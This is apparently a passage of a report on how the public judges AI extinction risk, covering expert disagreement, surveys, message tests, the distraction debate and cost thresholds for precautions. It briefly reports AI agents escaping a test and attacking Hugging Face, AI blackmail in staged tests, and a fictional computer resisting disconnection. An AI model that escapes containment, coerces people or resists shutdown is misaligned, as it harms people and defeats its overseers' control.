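A listener who can't judge the technical points can sometimes notice that one speaker answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman warns that a skilled debater may sound better informed without being so. LeCun has called "BS" on the debate about P(doom). That remark doesn't answer any objection, but anyone who knows his view only from a magazine article hasn't heard his case. A fair test would require a long exchange between the two sides, and few people will sit through one.

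Agreement between opponents is stronger evidence than agreement between allies, because opponents are less likely to have copied each other. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, struggles to see how AI could cause extinction, but he lists job losses and the concentration of power among its risks. Campaigners who fear extinction also worry about these two risks. A non-specialist can therefore take both risks seriously without first deciding who is right about extinction.

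These tests give a non-specialist slightly more reason to believe Hinton and Bengio than LeCun, but far too little to settle on a probability. Goldman explains when the seemingly easier method of counting the experts on each side fails. Suppose Maria thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI poses a serious risk. She believes a particular expert would warn of a serious risk 80 per cent of the time if it were real and 40 per cent of the time if it weren't.

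| What Maria hears | Odds that the risk is real | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One expert's warning | 0.8 to 0.4, or 2 to 1 | 67% |
| The same warning from a second expert, equally reliable, who reached it separately | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| The same warning from a second expert who always repeats the first | 2 to 1 | 67% |

A thousand people who always repeat the first expert would leave Maria at 67 per cent. In general, a second expert's agreement should only increase her confidence if

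P(second agrees | first warns, risk real) > P(second agrees | first warns, risk not real).

More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", but many of them work together and read the same things, so their signatures count as far fewer than 1,300 independent opinions. The same applies to the "large, quiet majority" of AI researchers who, according to the computer scientist Chris Manning, don't share the fear of extinction. Their number is weak evidence against the risk if most of them have never examined the question and assume their colleagues are right.

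### Films and novels

People encounter AI catastrophe in fiction long before they hear an argument for it. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, complains that stories teach people to expect a heroic struggle and a happy ending. Stories also tend to portray AI as evil or as wanting to be human, whereas the argument for existential risk doesn't require malice. Some fiction is closer to that argument, such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the ship's computer turns on astronauts who plan to disconnect it. This illustrates instrumental convergence fairly well.

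Films can also make people dismiss the danger, because anything that resembles *Terminator* is easy to laugh off. There is little evidence on which effect is stronger. When Engagious told its August 2026 groups about the attack on Hugging Face, participants brought up *2001*, *I, Robot*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. But the script had already mentioned science fiction and Hollywood, so we can't tell from these groups how often people think of films unprompted. Perhaps films rarely change anyone's opinion, and people who are already worried mention *Terminator* because it is the quickest way to express their worry.

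### Reported incidents

An incident lets outsiders see for themselves something that only specialists could have predicted. In its August groups, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a plain account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants hadn't heard of the attack, although it had happened a month earlier, and many were horrified. Engagious says participants then stopped seeing catastrophic risks as implausible fearmongering. But it had also rewritten other parts of the script and had no control group, so the account of the attack may explain only part of the change.

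News of incidents can mislead because journalists report what is unusual. Readers can learn little from one spectacular failure about how often AI agents misbehave or whether a much worse failure is likely. The absence of a catastrophe can mislead too. According to PauseAI, one reason people dismiss the risk is that the world has never ended. This is weak evidence of safety, because everyone alive would observe it however great past dangers had been. The many failed prophecies of doom are a better reason for doubt, because they show how easily people believe such prophecies on poor evidence.

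### Using chatbots

People's own experience with AI feels like evidence they can use without trusting anyone else. Eom, Mackey and colleagues surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and 53 per cent had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real. Only 22 per cent agreed that generative AI, which produces text and images, could make the right decisions without human supervision. Someone who has seen a chatbot make such mistakes may reasonably doubt that it could outwit humanity. But an ordinary chatbot is a poor guide to what AI agents can do when a company gives them tools and many hours to work, and 42 per cent of respondents agreed that generative AI "can only do what humans tell them to do".

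People who use AI heavily tend to trust AI companies more. In the Morning Consult survey, the 18 per cent of adults who used AI several times a day trusted an AI company's chief executive over their member of Congress on AI regulation, by 44 to 34 per cent. Adults overall preferred their member of Congress, by 34 to 26 per cent. Using AI may build trust in its makers, or people who already trust its makers may use it more.

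Some people also ask chatbots what to think. A third of adults told Morning Consult that they were likely to ask AI which candidate best matched their views. The philosopher Jeff Sebo warned that chatbots can "seem neutral and objective" while expressing a contested view, according to CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026).

### The argument itself

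A non-specialist can check whether the argument's conclusion follows from its premises and consider which premise is weakest, even though she can't measure how often training produces misaligned systems.

She can also multiply the probabilities of the premises. If she thinks each of the four is 80 per cent likely, assuming the earlier ones are true, the whole argument has a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 41 per cent chance of being right. At 50 per cent each, the chance is about 6 per cent. An argument in which every step sounds plausible can therefore mislead her, because it can still be more likely wrong than right. For the same reason, two sensible people who differ moderately on each step can end up very far apart on the conclusion.

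Another danger is that newcomers settle on a simple solution. PauseAI's examples include an off switch, raising AI like a child, and Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. These are natural suggestions, and a person who hears no reply to them may think she has refuted the argument for existential risk.

People who reason about the argument's premises usually still take some things on trust. Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* gives a two-sentence version of the argument without jargon, and the first sentence begins "Many experts believe". There is little evidence on how many people have reached their view mainly by reasoning about the premises.

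### The deficit model and the Cumbrian sheep farmers

Experts often assume that the public disagrees with them because it lacks facts, and that supplying them will bring agreement. Science communication researchers call this the deficit model. Both sides of the AI debate tend to assume this. Enthusiasts say that people fear AI because they don't understand it, while PauseAI tells supporters that those who dismiss the risk "probably haven't been shown the same information as you have".

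In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 48.3 per cent of people with a high-school education or less gave AI's risk to society one of the two highest ratings, as did 48.1 per cent of those with a four-year degree. Support for industry funding of AI research was higher among those with a degree, at 61 per cent compared with 39 per cent. The similar risk ratings provide little support for the deficit model, which implies that educated people would see the risk differently because they know more of the facts. However, a degree is only a rough measure of what someone knows about AI, and the question wasn't about extinction.

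The classic case against the model comes from Cumbria, in north-west England. In May 1986 thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto upland farms there. Scientists and politicians said the effects would be negligible. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, and said the ban would last about three weeks. It lasted 26 years on some farms, according to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026).

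The scientists had reasons for their three-week forecast. Lambs lose about half of their caesium every 12 days, so a lamb at 1,500 becquerels per kilogram, a level officials had found in May, would fall below the limit of 1,000 in about a week if it took in no more caesium. The scientists expected the soil to bind the caesium, as the clay soils they had studied did. But the hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays available to plants, so the grass took it up and the lambs kept eating it.

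The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers at length. His 1992 paper *Misunderstood misunderstanding* describes several mistakes that the farmers could have prevented.

| What the experts said or did | What they missed | Did the farmers know? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted that contamination would fall within weeks | Peat doesn't lock caesium away as clay does | No |
| Told farmers to keep lambs on the cleaner valley grass | The valleys have so little grass that the flock would strip it in days | Yes |
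| Fenced sheep into plots to test whether a mineral, bentonite, would bind the caesium | Hill sheep are used to roaming and lose condition when fenced in | Yes, and they said so |
| Suggested straw as feed | Hill sheep won't eat it, according to one farmer | Yes |

The experts later abandoned the bentonite trial for the reason the farmers had given.

The farmers also judged the scientists much as Goldman would recommend. They remembered the failed forecast and noticed that nobody admitted the mistake. They watched inspectors test the sheep, and one farmer described how 13 or 14 animals failed, then only three when the inspector measured them again. Many suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, the nearby nuclear site, because the authorities had been secretive about a fire there in 1957. Scientists replied that the mix of caesium isotopes pointed clearly to Chernobyl. They later conceded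 that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl, and the rest from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. So the farmers were right to doubt the official certainty, but those who insisted that none of the caesium came from Chernobyl were also wrong.

Wynne concludes that people judge information partly by how the institutions behind it have treated them. Nisbet's account of later events supports this. Farmers came to trust scientists from a local research institute who spoke plainly and were open about uncertainty, and they gained confidence in the measurements by helping to take them. They continued to distrust central government.

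*Woolly thinking in the field*, a sceptical Times Higher Education review of similar research, points out that the local people in these studies had great difficulty understanding the science and rarely knew where to find reliable information. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats local knowledge as a substitute for science. The farmers knew about sheep and grass but had no special insight into soil chemistry. Similarly, a nurse has no special insight into whether an AI system will seek power, but she may know better than its developers whether tired colleagues would overrule it. Her knowledge matters if people could lose control gradually by handing over one decision after another.

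### What campaigners advise, and Ng's comparison with past panics

The Center for AI Safety advises supporters to listen first, start from shared values, admit uncertainty and leave people with some hope, which avoids the worst faults of the deficit model. It also recommends pointing to real incidents, although one of its examples, AI blackmailing people, is best known from staged tests.

ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public* likewise recommends starting with what already worries the listener. That is sensible, since *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found existential risk to be the weakest theme for mobilising people. But ControlAI relies more on authority, and supplies quotations from Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Amodei. When someone is sceptical, it suggests acknowledging their point, then building a "bridge" back to the core message. If they doubt that the risk is real, its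 sample reply is that the heads of AI companies are worried too. This doesn't address the doubt, and it is the kind of warning that failed to convince the conservatives Engagious studied.

PauseAI says people don't believe the warnings because denial protects them from a frightening thought. It says they find it more comforting to believe that AI companies are hyping their products or that campaigners are a cult. This may be true of some people, but a comforting belief can still be correct. PauseAI also addresses the charge of hype directly, arguing that many who warn have nothing to gain and that the companies said almost nothing about the risks until May 2023. The second point is overstated, since Altman called superintelligence "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in 2015, according to New Humanist.

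Ng explains the opposite belief in a similar way. In *Existential Risk?*, a letter he published a week after the 2023 statement on extinction, he endorses the investor Marc Andreessen's argument that each new technology sets off a "predictable moral panic". His examples include fears that novels would corrupt the young, lifts would cause brain fever and recorded sound would harm babies.

These examples are a good reason not to treat fear as evidence of danger. But they come from a website that collects foolish fears, so they don't show how often warnings about technology turn out to be wrong. A fair count would also include the warnings that proved right, such as those about asbestos, leaded petrol and the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Ng notes that the fear of AI differs from the earlier panics in having "buy-in from prominent scientists". He also says he doesn't understand how AI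 could cause extinction, and promises to keep an open mind and talk to people who think it could. That is a better response to disagreement than LeCun's "BS" or ControlAI's bridge.

ControlAI chooses its comparisons just as selectively, favouring nuclear power and aviation, where the dangers were real and regulation helped. Aviation became safe largely because investigators could learn from each crash. People might learn from small AI failures in the same way, but they could not learn from a permanent loss of control.

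## What hearing the extinction argument does to people

Researchers have begun to test whether warnings about AI change people's minds, by surveying people before and after a talk or showing different messages to different groups. Campaigners want to know whether to mention extinction, and critics suspect that mentioning it makes people care less about the harms AI does now.

### Changes in people's estimates

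On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke to about 180 people at Harvard University. He made his case for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, using objections gathered from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. One objection was that language models learn from human writing, which may make them better than earlier kinds of AI at interpreting what people want.

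Attendees could fill in the same anonymous online survey before and after the event, and Kestin and Soares matched both sets of answers for 89 of them. The main question was how likely future AI was to cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", so the answers are estimates for a world with little new regulation. People chose one of seven ranges, from under 5 per cent to above 95 per cent, and Kestin and Soares calculated averages from the midpoints.

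The mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median rose much more, from 50 to 70 per cent, but it could only move from the midpoint of one answer range to the midpoint of another. Most people, 54 of the 89, gave the same answer both times, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

| How much people had heard before | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
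| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 points |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 points |

(The one remaining person had heard nothing before.)

Chance is a poor explanation for the newcomers' answers. If people who changed their minds were equally likely to go up or down, all nine newcomers who changed theirs would go up only once in 2⁹ = 512 tries. Chance could easily explain the experts' answers, because only two changed their minds, and both would go down one time in four. The experts were also self-described, and nobody verified their expertise.

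Ruling out chance doesn't show that the argument persuaded anyone. Kestin and Soares had no control group, so they can't tell how many people would have changed their answer just because they were asked again an hour later, or because they sensed what the speaker hoped to hear. Anonymity reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it. Of the 129 people who answered the first survey, 40 have no matching second one, and if sceptics were more likely to leave early, the rise looks bigger than it was. The survey also waited until after the event to ask people how much they had heard beforehand. Those surprised by the talk may have underestimated how much they had known, which would make newcomers seem easier to persuade than they are.

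The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. Before Soares spoke, their mean estimate was about three times the 16.2 per cent that AI researchers gave in 2023. It is hard to say how this affected the size of the change. People who attend such a talk may be unusually open to its argument, but those who already believe it have less room to raise their estimates.

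Soares co-wrote the book, gave the talk and then co-wrote the study of its effect, so he had an interest in the result. To their credit, he and Kestin report that no expert moved up, and they acknowledge most of the weaknesses above. But the study is still weaker evidence than the same results would be from someone with nothing to promote.

People also left more confident, with mean confidence rising from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale and the share who were "very" or "completely" confident rising from 17 to 28 per cent. Those whose estimates went up tended to gain confidence too, which Kestin and Soares take as further evidence that people were updating their beliefs. That may be so, but people who are persuaded by a bad argument also become more confident. The biggest gain, 0.8 of a point, was among those who had heard only a little before, and an hour with one speaker is little basis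 for certainty about a question that divides researchers so widely. A useful test would be to have Yann LeCun speak to a second audience for an hour. If they left equally confident that the risk is tiny, at least one audience would have gained confidence without becoming more accurate.

Hearing counterarguments may matter a good deal. AI Impacts tested arguments for AI risk on about 570 people, according to an automated summary, PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*. When participants saw counterarguments as well, more of them lowered their estimate of the risk than raised it. Without counterarguments, estimates rose by an average of only 1.3 per cent. The Harvard audience also heard counterarguments, but its estimates rose, perhaps because Soares was there to answer each one.

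Asking people whether they have changed their minds gives larger effects. In a pilot study by Wilson, people read a three-minute explanation of superintelligence, and 52 per cent said afterwards that they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. At Harvard, only a third gave a higher probability estimate after an hour. Concern is different from probability, but people may also report a change because the question prompts them to.

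### Being moved to act

People can raise their estimate of the risk by 20 points and still not act on it. The Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as marketing veterans now focused on AI safety, tested which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Its study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, used 18 messages, three on each of six themes. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 people across the United States each saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

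Messages about jobs did best, and those about children did very well. Weapons of mass destruction came next with a modest score. People rejected messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk more often than they chose them, and existential risk came last. The paper's summary says existential risk came last "across all demographics", which is a slight exaggeration, since it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

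Forcing people to choose stops them from calling everything compelling, but their choices only give a ranking. Suppose Tom would sign a petition about any of the six themes and Sara would sign none, but both find jobs more compelling than extinction. Their answers would look identical. So the test can't show whether warnings about either extinction or jobs move people. In the Foundation's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

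Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. One of the mental health messages, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's average score. Without it, the average was zero, meaning people chose and rejected the theme's messages about equally often. Better-written messages about extinction might also have scored higher, though the Foundation found that a message's theme mattered more than its style.

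Extinction also came last in a larger British trial, described in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In March 2026, the research organisation Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms, then measured their willingness to act. Extinction scored 14 on an index where environmental harm scored 100. The index seems to compare the harms with each other, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that only 14 per cent of people would act. Jobs scored only 58, which suggests either that Britons differ from Americans or that the message people find most compelling isn't always the one that makes them act.

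Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial. That may be part of the problem with the extinction argument, because a warning that everyone could die doesn't by itself give people anyone to be angry with. A message that blamed particular companies for taking the risk might do better, but it would need to be tested separately.

### Why extinction might be a weak message

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* offers three psychological explanations. The first is that reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss the message and cling to what they already believe. The second is that people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold in five years, but few people intuitively expect this, so a story about AI rapidly improving AI feels unrealistic. The third is that people engage most with information they can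 relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

All three are plausible, but according to the paper, none comes from experiments on AI. Any of them would put extinction at the bottom of the ranking, so the message test can't distinguish between them.

The 1983 film *The Day After* showed Americans a nuclear war, and the paper accepts that it affected public opinion and policy. The paper attributes the film's success to viewers having seen pictures of Hiroshima and, in many cases, remembering the Second World War. That explanation fits the idea that people need something familiar to relate to. But the film's success undermines the idea that reminders of death make people turn away, because few films can have reminded viewers of their own deaths more forcefully.

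People also seem willing to think about extinction when asked. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies in which 2,147 participants in the United States and China considered preventing extinction a priority for society and thought it deserved far more resources. But the studies weren't specifically about AI, and people who have agreed to answer questions about extinction can't ignore the subject as easily as people scrolling past an advert.

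More Americans seem to have connected AI with extinction during 2026, but this doesn't directly refute the three explanations. The Seismic Foundation was trying to explain why people don't act, and people can become aware of a danger without acting on it. Unease about AI can also have other causes. *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, a King's College London survey of 2,055 British adults from June 2026, found that 42 per cent deliberately limited their use of AI, largely because of privacy and security.

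The focus groups Engagious ran that summer are more informative. In July, participants supported all six proposed policies, including government testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Many people found the larger dangers believable only after the account of the attack on Hugging Face in August, although Engagious had expected that starting with familiar problems would be enough.

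If fear of death were the main obstacle, a more believable threat should have made people more defensive, but it seems to have made them less so. This is only weak evidence against the first explanation, because there was no control group. It is little evidence for or against the second, because people can be alarmed by a break-in without understanding exponential growth. It fits the third only loosely, because the attack hadn't affected participants' lives. The availability heuristic, which the paper mentions elsewhere, may be a better explanation. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, and until July 2026 there was no well-known example of AI agents escaping a test and attacking a company.

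### Concern about present harms

Warnings about extinction would do harm if they made people care less about deepfakes or biased algorithms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested for this effect in 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. All participants came from the paid-survey website Prolific.

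In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ only in content. Everyone then rated the risks. The table shows how the ratings of people who read about extinction differed from the control group's.

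| What people rated | Scale | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (first) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (first) | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm within ten years | 1–10 | +0.36* (second) | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm if it happens | 1–10 | −0.42* (second) | +0.11* |

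\* Not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

Hoes and Gilardi needed the correction because they had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and that many tests would, on average, produce three or four significant results by chance alone.

Distraction would show up as negative numbers in the last three rows, and only one number there is negative. That result, from the second experiment, narrowly missed significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the true effect in the third experiment was between −0.2 and +0.4 points on the ten-point scale, so a small distraction effect is still possible but a large one is unlikely. In the first experiment, reading about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing immediate harm, perhaps because any bad news about a technology makes its other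 dangers easier to believe.

The article's title goes slightly further than this. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

The ratings are also an imperfect test of distraction. A person can rate both extinction and deepfakes ten out of ten, but distraction is a worry because time and money are limited. Hoes and Gilardi did have some participants rank the risks and offered them a petition, which comes closer to a real choice, but their main conclusion rests on the separate ratings. And five headlines are very different from months of news coverage.

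The Harvard, Seismic and Zurich studies together suggest that hearing the argument makes some people think AI is more dangerous, especially if the subject is new to them, without making them noticeably less worried about present harms. The studies offer little evidence that extinction is the best subject for campaigners who want the public to act. None of the three surveyed the same people again weeks later, so the changes they found may not have lasted.

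### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Many people who make the distraction argument are thinking of governments and funders at least as much as individuals. According to *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, said in November 2025 that AI was already causing deaths, which she blamed on job losses, surveillance of citizens, false information and the concentration of power in too few hands. A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks now.

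Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument from the critics' public statements. In their version, talk of extinction brings AI companies more hype and investment, lets their executives dominate debates about policy, steers those debates towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for technology that doesn't exist yet. If it has these effects, it distracts from present harms. This doesn't fully explain why present harms would lose out, so a more complete version might be:

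1. Talk of extinction draws attention, money or lawmakers' time to the risk of extinction.
2. Much of this would otherwise have gone to the harms AI does now.
3. Efforts to prevent extinction don't make up for the loss by reducing present harms as well.
4. Present harms deserve those resources more.
5. Therefore, people should talk less about extinction.

The first premise is hard to deny. Campaigners talk about extinction precisely because they want people to pay attention to it.

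The second is much less certain. The philosopher Huw Price asks in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. This is a good answer to someone worried about individuals' feelings, and the experiments support it, but it works less well for institutions. A parliamentary committee with time for ten hearings can't hold twenty, however much its members care. But the hearing it drops to make room for one on extinction might have been about pensions or fisheries, in which case nobody working on biased algorithms has lost anything.

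As for the third, some precautions help with both kinds of risk. Independent audits, testing before release and protection for whistleblowers could catch a discriminatory system as well as a dangerous one. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make existential risks worse, so reducing them may help to prevent a catastrophe. For example, a country flooded with disinformation might handle any emergency badly. But the overlap is only partial. Swoboda and colleagues mention removing biased material from training data, which may do little to prevent extinction. The Seismic Foundation also warns that a campaign about present harms could lead only to age limits for chatbots.

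The fourth premise depends on how large the risk of extinction is. Two people could agree about where all the money and time has gone and still disagree about whether it was a distraction, because one thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in a million and the other thinks it is one in ten. The argument therefore can't persuade someone who thinks the risk is substantial unless it comes with separate reasons to think the risk is small. That person could equally argue that deepfakes are distracting people from the risk of extinction.

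### Funding, laws and research agendas

Experiments on individuals can't settle whether institutions have neglected present harms. The evidence on that question is weaker and varies by type of resource.

**Funding.** Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to 25.2 billion dollars, just as warnings about extinction became prominent. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both, and they are surely right, since it gave investors a popular product to get excited about. The effect on charitable giving is harder to judge. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Work on present harms lost that money only if those donors would otherwise have funded it, and many might have given to causes unrelated to AI. Swoboda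 and colleagues also cite evidence from 2023 that organisations working on AI ethics were still receiving money, and that public interest in the subject had held steady or grown. This counts against an immediate collapse in funding, but it doesn't cover later years, and those organisations might have grown faster without the competition.

Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI companies used warnings of extinction to protect themselves from regulation. He says they direct attention to future threats, unlike tobacco companies, which called for more research into the harms of smoking. By his account, European Union documents about AI from 2021 concentrated on proven harms. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction and moments later praised the American companies'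 voluntary rules. A few months after that, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

This is suggestive, but it relies heavily on the order of events. The companies had obvious commercial reasons to oppose the Act and would probably have lobbied against it even if nobody had mentioned extinction. Frightening the public is also a risky way to avoid regulation, as Swoboda and colleagues note.

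American lawmakers did roughly the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills about present problems such as deepfakes, and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order of 2023 covered bias, fraud and job losses. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but he has also dismissed warnings about extinction, so they are unlikely to be the reason. In Britain, a House of Lords committee called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Most of these examples come from Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. But the examples are easy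 to check, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that concern about extinction had crowded everything else out of lawmaking.

The critics have a better case about international meetings. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) describes a "visibility gap" between the harms that researchers have documented and the largely hypothetical ones that some of the most influential international initiatives discuss. Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit did emphasise existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues reply that global meetings should concentrate on global dangers, much as climate summits discuss warming more than local air pollution. That is a reasonable defence of one summit, but disinformation crosses borders too. The article on the Global Digital Compact cites Kenya, which suffered waves of misinformation even before large language models arrived.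 If a summit leaves out their concerns, Californians can still turn to their own legislature, but people in poorer countries may have much less power over the foreign companies whose products affect them.

**Research.** *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that the stories people tell about AI's risks shape what institutions study and fund. The second premise is most plausible here, because a researcher who spends ten years on misalignment can't spend those years on surveillance. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the donors' money created a pipeline of people into jobs at AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Some of them might otherwise have studied the harms AI does now, but others started working on AI's risks only because they feared extinction.

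## What follows from a very low estimate

Huw Price thinks a very low estimate of the risk from AI isn't enough by itself to justify ignoring it. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, he argues that the worse a disaster would be, the more unlikely it must be before people can ignore it. He offers the title as a slogan and hopes it will become as familiar as "correlation is not causation".

### Price's argument

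1. The worse an outcome would be, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it.
2. Human extinction would be worse than almost anything else that people guard against.
3. So people can safely ignore the risk of extinction from AI only if its probability is extremely low.
4. Nobody has shown that it is that low, and several leading scientists think it is much higher.
5. Therefore, people should not ignore it.

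The first premise matches how people treat other dangers. Price borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one could kill the patient.

Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after its launch in January 1986, killing all seven crew. Cold weather had made the seals in its booster rockets fail. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals, had warned of this danger six months earlier, and they argued for hours against the launch the day before. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management claimed to aim for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, whereas the engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman expected about one in 100. Even if the managers didn't believe the engineers,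 the chance that they might be right was enough reason to delay the launch. But because Price chose a case that ended in disaster, it can't show how many false alarms are worth tolerating.

The third premise leaves open how low is low enough. Price suggests the standard of commercial aviation, about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and says the risk from AI should be lower still. This comparison is the weakest part of his argument. Flights happen repeatedly, and it is unclear what in AI corresponds to a single flight. A standard for acceptable risk is also not enough to decide which precautions to take, because that depends on what they cost and how well they work.

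On the fourth premise, Price accepts that the Challenger engineers had clearer expertise, since they had designed the part that failed. He claims only that the editors of *Nature*, who called warnings about AI fearmongering, could not have known that AI wasn't dangerous. Price used to run a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, so he has some professional interest in people taking it seriously, but his argument doesn't rely on his authority.

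### The action threshold

The action threshold is the lowest probability of a harm at which a given precaution is worth its cost. Let p be the probability of the harm, L the loss if it happens, C the cost of the precaution, and r the fraction of the risk that the precaution removes. Without the precaution, the expected loss is pL. The precaution reduces this by prL, so it is worth taking when prL is greater than C, or

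p > C / (rL).

Suppose governments could spend 10 billion dollars on inspecting powerful AI systems, and that this would remove 1 per cent of the risk of extinction. If 8 billion people would die, and each life counts as 1 million dollars, then L is 8 quadrillion dollars. The threshold is

10 billion / (0.01 × 8 quadrillion) = 0.000125,

which is 0.0125 per cent, or 1 in 8,000. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent is well above this, so she has reason to support the inspections even though she is 99.9 per cent sure that the catastrophe won't happen. If she put it at one in a million, the inspections would be worth only 80 million dollars to her, and she should oppose spending 10 billion.

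The answer depends heavily on how well the precaution works.

| Fraction of the risk removed (r) | Action threshold | Worth 10 billion dollars if p is 0.1%? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.00125% (1 in 80,000) | Yes |
| 1% | 0.0125% (1 in 8,000) | Yes |
| 0.1% | 0.125% (1 in 800) | No, but only just |
| 0.01% | 1.25% (1 in 80) | No |
| 0% | None | No |
| −1% (it adds to the risk) | None | No |

A precaution with a negative r raises the risk, so it is never worth taking for the sake of safety. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, inspections with an r of −1 per cent would waste 10 billion dollars and add 80 billion dollars of expected harm. A rule could have a negative r if it slowed down careful companies and let careless ones overtake them. Bostrom (2026) warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. Such precautions do more damage when the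 risk is greater, so people who are very worried about AI have the most reason to check that a proposed remedy works.

Usually nobody knows r, but one reasonable approach is to average its possible values. If the inspections are equally likely to remove 1 per cent of the risk or to do nothing, the average is 0.5 per cent and the threshold doubles to 0.025 per cent. If they are equally likely to remove 1 per cent or add 1 per cent, the average is zero and they are not yet worth paying for. It would still be worth paying to find out whether they work. At a risk of 0.1 per cent, inspections that work are worth 70 billion dollars after costs, and there is an even chance that they work, so knowing for certain would be worth up to 35 billion dollars.

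In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) finds less support for precautions against very small risks. He values an American life at about 10 million dollars, roughly the figure US agencies use, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars per person, more than a year's economic output per person. In his baseline model, where the risk is 1 per cent, the United States should spend 15.8 per cent of its output each year for a decade on reducing it, even if nobody cares about future generations. When he lowers the risk to 0.1 per cent, the best amount to spend falls to zero.

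This differs from the inspection example mainly because Jones assumes that spending an entire year's output would remove only a quarter of the risk. Removing 1 per cent of the risk would then cost hundreds of billions of dollars rather than 10 billion. He also ran 10 million simulations with the risk anywhere between zero and 2 per cent. The best amount to spend was zero in a third of them and at least 1 per cent of output a year in 65 per cent. These shares depend on the ranges he chose. There is no good data on how much spending reduces the risk, so two people who agree about the probability of catastrophe could still disagree about whether to spend anything.

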